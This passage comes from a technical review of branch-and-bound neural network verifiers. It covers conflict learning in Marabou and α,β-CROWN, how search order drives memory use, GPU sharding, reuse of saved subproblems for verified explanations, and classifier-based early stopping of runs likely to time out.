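Davis and Wu go further and make learning the purpose of lookahead. Before the search, their method turns each unstable ReLU on and then off, and runs a quick bound computation each time. If one state proves infeasible, the ReLU must always be in the other. If one state determines the state of a second ReLU, the method records an implication. In the worked example, turning a on means that the input to b is at most −1, so "a on" implies "b off".

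If the verifier has that implication from the start, the worked example needs 7 subproblems in every order. The verifier splits each of the two halves on a and closes all four parts. A fact established before the search doesn't affect the order-invariance result, because it is the same for every order.

The method then combines the implications with conflicts from the search:

- At each new subproblem, a SAT solver checks whether the splits contradict the recorded facts. If they do, the verifier closes the subproblem without computing a bound.
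- When a subproblem closes, the method uses the implications to shorten the conflict. Given "a, b and c cannot all be on", it derives "b off" from "a on", notices the contradiction with "b on" and drops c.
- If the implications are not enough, it adds the splits back one at a time, most restrictive first, and stops when a quick bound computation shows that the combination is infeasible.
- If the search proves that some ReLU has the same state everywhere, the method can run the lookahead again with that state fixed. It does so only when no other split is in force, so the new facts hold for the whole problem.

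The second and third steps depend on which subproblems have closed so far, so the order matters again.

Davis and Wu added this method to Marabou, which already had PICID, and to α,β-CROWN, which already had BICCOS. The table shows the results for true properties. The last two columns give the average number of subproblems for the properties each version proved.

| Verifier and benchmark | Proved before | Proved after | Subproblems before | Subproblems after |
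|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 1,724 | 795 |
| Marabou, digits | 102 | 137 | 16 | 13 |
| Marabou, safeNLP | 242 | 266 | 3,983 | 2,309 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 2,447 | 1,583 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 4,434 | 2,713 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 9,096 | 2,652 |
| α,β-CROWN, tinyimagenet | 131 | 135 | 1,684 | 1,763 |

These averages are stronger evidence than those in the BICCOS comparison. On six of the seven benchmarks, the new version proved more properties and needed fewer subproblems on average, even though the additional properties were presumably among the harder ones.

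Most of the direct checks found nothing. The SAT solver closed about 1% of the subproblems it checked in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α,β-CROWN. Shortening succeeded on at least 93% of conflicts in Marabou, but on only 16% to 47% in α,β-CROWN. The lookahead took 19% of the running time on the digit networks and at most 6% elsewhere.

The method was less helpful on false properties. On safeNLP, Marabou found 575 counterexamples with it and 596 without. Davis and Wu attribute the loss to chance, because learning slightly changes the order in which Marabou explores subproblems. This loss could not occur in α,β-CROWN, because a gradient attack had found every counterexample before branch and bound began.

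### Which order produces the most useful conflicts

Without learning, every order closes the same subproblems, so the same conflicts are available in each. The order determines only when each conflict appears and how much work it can still save. Ideally, a verifier would find its short conflicts first, while most of the tree is still unexplored.

Breadth-first search reaches the subproblems with the fewest splits early, which is the argument for using it in BICCOS, but it may open much of the tree before it closes any subproblem. Depth-first search closes its first subproblem sooner, as in the worked example, but at the end of a long path, so it relies more on shortening the conflict. SAT solvers have long combined depth-first search with clause learning, and they do a lot of work to shorten the clauses. Worst bound first seems poorly suited to learning, because it works on the subproblems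 that are furthest from closing. Taking the highest bound first, as BICCOS does in its preliminary trees, produces conflicts soonest, but they may come from easy parts of the tree and be of little use in the hard ones.

Batching reduces the differences between orders. BICCOS shortens conflicts only during the first 40 rounds of the search, and with a batch size of 1,024, every order selects the same subproblems in at least the first eleven of those rounds. Large batches also delay the use of each conflict until the next round, by which time the verifier may have split hundreds of subproblems that the conflict would have closed.

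None of these experiments measured the effect of order on learning. Zhou and colleagues tested the cuts, the extra trees and the solver's cuts separately, but always searched breadth-first with BICCOS. Davis and Wu mention the change of order only as a side effect. A direct test would run one verifier with a fixed batch size on a large set of true properties, change only the rule for picking the next subproblem, and count the subproblems. Repeating the test with learning switched off would provide a control, because the counts should then be the same in every order.

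## What happens when memory or time runs out

Even a complete verifier returns no verdict if it runs out of memory or time before it finishes. Search order strongly affects memory use because it determines how many open subproblems the verifier must hold at once.

### How large the frontier gets

Each split removes one subproblem from the frontier and adds two, and each closure removes one. At any moment, therefore,

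open subproblems = 1 + splits − closures.

After a given number of splits, one search order can use less memory than another only if it has closed more subproblems.

Suppose no subproblem closes in the first 20 levels of the tree. Breadth-first search finishes each level before it starts the next, so the frontier doubles at each level and reaches 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subproblems at depth 20. Depth-first search takes one subproblem at a time and reaches the same depth after 20 splits. It then holds the current subproblem and one unexplored sibling at each level, 21 in total. If the tree ends there, the frontier never grows larger.

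Worst-bound-first search can need as much memory as breadth-first search. If every split raises the lower bound by the same amount, all the subproblems at one depth have smaller lower bounds than those at the next, so the search proceeds level by level. But if one child of each split keeps its parent's bound and the other's rises, the search follows the first child down the tree and needs no more memory during the descent than depth-first search. The user can't tell in advance which kind of tree a problem will produce.

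Pruning reduces these numbers sharply. If a quarter of all new subproblems close immediately, each level is only 1.5 times as large as the previous one, and breadth-first search holds about 3,300 subproblems at depth 20 instead of a million. If a tenth close immediately, it holds about 127,000.

Depth-first search also works in batches, which a graphics processor needs to run efficiently. Let B be the batch size, and suppose again that nothing closes. At first the verifier has fewer than B open subproblems and takes all of them, so the frontier doubles each round until it reaches B at depth log₂ B. From then on, each round removes the newest B subproblems and adds 2B. At depth d the frontier therefore holds

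B(d − log₂ B + 1)

subproblems. With B = 1 this gives 21 at depth 20, as before. With B = 1,024 it gives 11,264, which is over 500 times as many but still only about 1% of the breadth-first figure.

### From subproblems to bytes

The wide CIFAR-10 network in the Oliva experiments has 6,244 ReLUs. If a verifier stores a lower and an upper bound on each ReLU's input as 4-byte numbers, each subproblem takes 6,244 × 2 × 4 = 49,952 bytes, or about 50 kB. The table uses this figure for a tree in which no subproblem closes before depth 20.

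| Search order | Batch size | Open subproblems | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | any | 1,048,576 | 52 GB |
| Worst bound first, least favourable tree | any | 1,048,576 | 52 GB |
| Depth-first | 4,096 | 36,864 | 1.8 GB |
| Depth-first | 1,024 | 11,264 | 0.56 GB |
| Depth-first | 1 | 21 | 1 MB |

Verifiers also store the split history and the multipliers β in the dual bound with each subproblem. The split history takes little space. At five bytes per split, enough for a ReLU's index and state, 20 splits take 100 bytes. The multipliers add one number per split.

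The relaxation slopes α can take much more memory. A single set has one slope for each unstable ReLU and takes at most 25 kB for this network. But a verifier can get tighter bounds by optimising a separate set for each quantity it bounds. If it bounds nine margins, one for each wrong label, the slopes take up to 225 kB per subproblem, and the million subproblems in the table would need 288 GB instead of 52 GB.

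Input splitting on small networks largely avoids running out of memory. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, a box's lower and upper bounds take 40 bytes, so a million boxes fit in 40 MB if the verifier recomputes the ranges of the hidden neurons for each box.

Each split adds at most one subproblem to the frontier, so whether memory or time runs out first depends on the verifier's speed. Faster bounds have made memory a more serious limit. On the network with 3,172 ReLUs, storing the two limits for each ReLU takes 25 kB per subproblem. Bunel and colleagues' verifier processed about one branch per second, so its frontier could grow by no more than about 0.1 GB in an hour. Xu and colleagues' verifier processed about 218 branches per second on the same easy problems, which could add 20 GB in an hour.

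Most of the Oliva experiments were far from this limit. A tree with 1,000 nodes has at most about 500 open subproblems, which take 25 MB on the wide network.

### What fills a graphics processor during search

In *Beta-CROWN*'s experiments, memory already limited the batch size to 8 on one residual network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tested whether a second graphics processor would help. They adapted two large-model training methods for use in α,β-CROWN. Both methods "shard" the network's weights, so each processor stores only part of them.

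In fully sharded data parallelism on two processors, each processor stores half of every weight matrix. The processors assemble each full matrix just before they need it and free it straight afterwards. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical. For bound propagation without search, sharding cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks, for example from 14.8 to 9.8 GB on a network with layers of 8,192 units.

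Tensor parallelism divides the computation as well as the weights. It nearly halved peak memory, from 26.8 to 13.5 GB, on a network with one very wide hidden layer. But on deeper networks, this implementation uses interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons, which loosened the bounds for a six-layer digit network by as much as 792 and made them useless for most proofs.

The savings disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of branch and bound on a six-layer digit network, first on one processor and then with the weights sharded across two.

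| Batch size | Subproblems | Peak memory, one processor | Peak memory on each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 211.7 MB | 215.7 MB |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537.3 MB | 1,541.4 MB |

The weights of this network take only about 1.5 MB, so there was almost no memory to save there, and communication between the processors added about 4 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead attribute the memory use to the "alpha tensors", the arrays that hold the slopes, and put their size at about 1.5 GB. This is roughly the entire peak at the larger batch size, but other working arrays must account for some of that peak, so the exact share of the slopes is uncertain.

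Sharding did reduce memory use during search on a medium-sized residual network, from 960 to 930 MB. On a larger one, where the verifier proved the property before it needed to split, sharding again increased peak memory slightly. The slopes for that network took over 4 GB and the weights about 95 MB.

In the digit experiment, peak memory rose by about 0.37 MB for each subproblem added to the batch. But the total number of subproblems also rose eightfold, so the experiment does not separate the memory used by the current batch from the memory used by the rest of the frontier. Ten rounds are too few to show how memory grows in a long search.

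In an early version of the experiment, the ordinary version of α,β-CROWN enlarged its batches automatically while the sharded version kept them fixed. The two were doing different amounts of work, so the 27-fold reduction in memory was not a fair measure of sharding. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that forces both to use the same batches. They say the next step is to shard the slopes.

### Ways to use less memory

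A verifier can keep the frontier in the computer's main memory and put only the current batch on the graphics processor. It then has to copy data in both directions every round, but this takes little time. For a batch of 400 on the network with 3,172 ReLUs, it copies 400 subproblems to the processor and up to 800 back, about 30 MB if it stores only the ranges. The copying takes 3 milliseconds at 10 GB per second, while bounding the batch takes nearly two seconds at the average speed of Xu and colleagues' verifier. Main memory can also fill up, so this method only raises the limit.

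Storing only the list of splits for each subproblem saves far more memory. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) save subproblems this way from one search for the next. Their verifier computes the ranges of the hidden neurons only once, at the root. To rebuild a subproblem, it can take the root's ranges and set one limit to zero for each ReLU on the list. At 100 bytes each, a million subproblems at depth 20 need about 105 MB instead of 52 GB. The method matters most for large networks. The largest network they tested has about 230,000 ReLUs, so storing two limits per ReLU would take 1.8 MB per subproblem, and the 20 GB of main memory in their experiments would hold only about 11,000 subproblems.

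However, the ranges don't tighten after a split, so the bounds are looser. A verifier that does tighten them would have to repeat that work every time it rebuilt a subproblem. It would also lose the slopes and multipliers it had optimised, so it would need more gradient steps to get back to the same bound.

A less drastic option is to store numbers with fewer digits. This is safe for the slopes because any value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, and one byte per slope may be enough. For the ranges, the verifier must round each lower limit down and each upper limit up, or it may exclude values that the neuron can take.

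A cap on the number of open subproblems guarantees that they fit in memory, but a verifier that drops subproblems to stay under the cap can no longer prove the property. It can still find a counterexample, as BaB-Attack does with beam search. It can also report a valid global lower bound if it records the lowest bound among the dropped subproblems, but the global bound can never rise above that value. When the list of open subproblems grows long, Xu and colleagues' verifier takes the safer approach of using linear programs to close some of them, though this makes bounding slower.

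Switching to depth-first search when memory runs short keeps the verifier complete as long as enough memory remains to explore the deepest branch. Suppose the verifier can store 100,000 subproblems and its batch size is 1,024. Each depth-first round adds at most 1,024 subproblems to the frontier, so going 20 levels deeper needs room for up to 20,480 more. The verifier can therefore process the subproblems with the worst bounds first until it holds about 79,500, work depth-first until enough of them have closed, and then switch back. If a branch is deeper than expected, the verifier can reduce the batch size, because with a batch of one, each further level adds only one subproblem.

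If the property is true and the verifier doesn't learn from closed subproblems, this switch adds no splits, because every order visits the same tree. But if the run later times out, the global lower bound may be weaker, because the worst bound elsewhere doesn't improve while the verifier works on one branch. If the property is false, the verifier may also choose a branch with no counterexample.

Current tools offer some of these remedies. Marabou searches depth-first with a stack. MathWorks' interface to α,β-CROWN has a setting that shares slopes between bounds, which saves memory but loosens the bounds. This setting is off by default but on in the published ACAS Xu configuration that MathWorks adopts. Sparse storage of slopes and hidden ranges, which can leave out ReLUs that are already stable, is on by default. Users can also reduce the batch size. The interface has no setting to cap the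 frontier, keep it in main memory or switch to depth-first search, but it covers only part of α,β-CROWN's configuration.

Published algorithms rarely specify what to do when memory is full. Zhang and colleagues describe Oliva's main loop as ending with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Zhou and colleagues describe the main loop in BICCOS as running until the frontier is empty or time is up. Neither description includes a stopping condition for memory. A program can stop at a time limit in an orderly way and report its global lower bound, but one that runs out of memory may crash and lose everything. To avoid that, a verifier can estimate before each round how much memory the new subproblems will need.

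Memory failures can also be hard to see in experimental results. Bunel and colleagues limited each run to 20 GB of memory and one or two hours. But their plots show the share of properties solved within a given time, so a run that exceeded the memory limit would look the same as one that timed out.

### What a timed-out run can still return

A run that times out returns no verdict, but the minimum margin must lie between the run's global lower bound and the lowest margin it found at any concrete input.

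If the verifier splits inputs, it can also return the boxes it has closed, throughout which the property holds. For example, if the inputs describe the state of a controlled vehicle and the search has closed three quarters of the region, an engineer could restrict the controller to the closed boxes or pass only the remaining quarter to another tool. Closed subproblems from ReLU splitting are harder to use this way, because their boundaries depend on the states of neurons inside the network.

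De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban make use of the answer "unknown" when they compute verified explanations, which identify the pixels that could affect a classifier's decision. Their program goes through the pixels and uses the verifier to check whether the label could change if one more pixel varied by up to ε along with all the pixels already proved irrelevant. If the verifier proves that the label can't change, the new pixel joins the irrelevant ones. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the pixel belongs to the explanation and stays fixed from then on.

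When a query times out, the standard method fixes the pixel, as it would after a counterexample. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban put the pixel in a separate "unknown" category and let it keep varying in later queries. Each later query therefore covers a larger region, which makes counterexamples easier to find, and a query that finds one ends before its time limit.

In the test, both methods had a limit of 60 seconds per query on the network with about 230,000 ReLUs. The table gives averages over three images from each dataset.

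| Images | Method | Pixels with a counterexample | Pixels with a timeout | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Standard | 0 | 452 | 14,318 s |
| Digits | Unknown pixels vary | 207 | 249 | 4,447 s |
| Colour photographs | Standard | 0 | 731 | 25,487 s |
| Colour photographs | Unknown pixels vary | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s |

The standard method spent hours on each image without finding a counterexample, so its explanations contained only pixels for which the verifier had stopped without an answer. The new method produced explanations of nearly the same size in less than a third of the time, and it showed which pixels had been proved to matter in combination with others. Three images per dataset is a very small sample, but the difference is large. On a smaller network of about 25,000 ReLUs, with ten images per dataset, the new method was four to eight times as fast.

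### Saving subproblems for a later query

If the user later gives the same question more time, the verifier can reload its open subproblems and continue. It doesn't need to redo the subproblems it has already closed.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban handle the harder case where the next query is similar but not identical. Their method saves the split lists of all leaves of the search tree, closed and unresolved, and the next query starts with these leaves as its frontier. This is sound because every input in the new region turns each ReLU on a list either on or off, so the leaves still cover the whole region. But the verifier must recompute bounds even for closed leaves, because the new region may contain inputs that the old one did not. The idea comes from IVAN, a verifier that reuses a search tree after small changes to the network.

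In one example, the verifier splits on ReLU 13 and then, in the half where that ReLU is off, on ReLU 11. The tree has three leaves: "13 on", "13 off, 11 on" and "13 off, 11 off". The next query starts from these three and skips the root and the subproblem "13 off". A binary tree with n leaves has n − 1 other nodes, so if the new query needs the same tree, reusing the leaves cuts the number of subproblems to bound from 2n − 1 to n, or roughly in half.

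The measured gains are close to that. On a small network with 100 ReLUs, reuse cut the average time per explanation from 477 to 275 seconds for traffic signs and from 198 to 111 seconds for colour photographs, speedups of about 1.7 and 1.8. On the two larger networks, reuse changed the time by less than 2%. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban suggest that with so many more ReLUs, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next.

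Saving too many leaves can slow the verifier down. On the network with about 25,000 ReLUs, digit explanations took 613 seconds on average when the program discarded any saved tree with more than 25 leaves, and 786 seconds when it kept trees of any size. On the small network, however, traffic-sign explanations took longer with a cap of 25 leaves (41 seconds) than with a cap of 500 (29 seconds).

These gains do not come from reusing unresolved subproblems after a timeout. The published algorithm saves them, but when the program tests pixels one at a time, it discards the leaves of a timed-out query and starts the next query from the root. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban expect that keeping them would cause more timeouts. The node counts above support this, because a timed-out search has nearly twice as many nodes as leaves, so bounding all its leaves again could take about half the time limit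 before the verifier made a new split. When the program tests pixels in groups, it goes back to the leaves from the query before the timeout.

Reusing the result of an attack helped more than reusing subproblems. The program keeps the input that came closest to changing the label in the previous query and varies only the newly added pixels, from 128 starting points at once. On the small network, this further reduced the traffic-sign time from 275 to 55 seconds. It also helped with digits on the larger networks, where reusing subproblems did not.

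### Stopping runs that will time out

A run that reaches its time limit without an answer uses the full time allowance. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, try to recognise such runs early and stop them. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the verifier on a set of training problems with the full time limit of 600 seconds, and record the state of the search every 10 seconds.
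2. For each of these checkpoints, train a classifier to predict whether a run in that state will time out. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees.
3. On a new problem, pause at every checkpoint and apply the classifier for that moment.
4. If its confidence in a timeout exceeds a threshold θ, stop and return "unknown". Otherwise continue.

Some of the classifier's inputs describe the problem before the search begins, such as the initial bounds, the number of unstable ReLUs and the lowest margin found by an attack. The rest describe the search's progress, including the number of subproblems, the share already closed, the depth of the tree, the global bounds and the time taken by the latest batch. For α,β-CROWN, the most useful inputs were the number of subproblems created, the number already bounded and the global lower bound. The number of unstable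 ReLUs limits the depth of the tree, but it had little predictive value, probably because few runs came near that depth in 600 seconds.

Kaulen and colleagues tested the method with α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, on up to 11 benchmarks each. With θ = 0.99, it saved 64% of the running time on average, with every combination of verifier and benchmark weighted equally. The table instead shows total time and total solved problems over all 27 combinations, which gives more weight to slower combinations.

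| Threshold θ | GPU hours | Share of full time | Problems solved | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 1,072 | 100% | 13,348 | – |
| 0.99 | 242 | 23% | 13,307 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 125 | 12% | 13,228 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 6% | 12,842 | 506 |

At the strictest threshold, the method lost 0.3% of the answers and saved 77% of the total time. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 saved only another 59 hours and lost 386 more answers.

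The overall loss rate looks low partly because verifiers solved many problems before the first checkpoint, when the method can't stop them. Among problems that took longer, the loss was sometimes severe. On the Marabou benchmark, each tool solved at most 15 problems after the first ten seconds. Even at θ = 0.99, VeriNet lost 8 answers there, more than half of its slow successes. The classifier had so few slow successes to learn from that it had little basis for recognising another. On a small convolutional network, α,β-CROWN lost 10 answers while saving about 15 minutes of computing.

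The savings also exclude the time needed to collect training data. Kaulen and colleagues ran every problem in full and then simulated early stopping on the recorded runs, training each time on four fifths of the problems and testing on the rest. If a user with 500 problems of similar difficulty and no earlier runs must run 400 in full to train the classifiers, and the other 100 take 64% less time, the total saving is only about 13%. The method is more useful for someone who verifies many similar problems over time. Training each classifier takes only about 0.16 seconds.

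Changing the search order would probably require new training data, because the number of open subproblems and the global lower bound are among the best predictors and both depend on that order. A low global bound after 100 seconds is a bad sign under worst-bound-first search, but under depth-first search it may only mean that the verifier hasn't yet returned to an early sibling.

Kaulen and colleagues count solved problems without separating proofs from counterexamples. Late counterexamples may be harder to predict than proofs, because a search can look hopeless until it finds one.

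A verifier could make these losses recoverable by saving its open subproblems whenever it stops early. If time remains after it has tried the other problems, it can resume the most promising stopped runs. Stored as lists of splits, a million open subproblems at depth 20 would take only about 100 MB of disk space.
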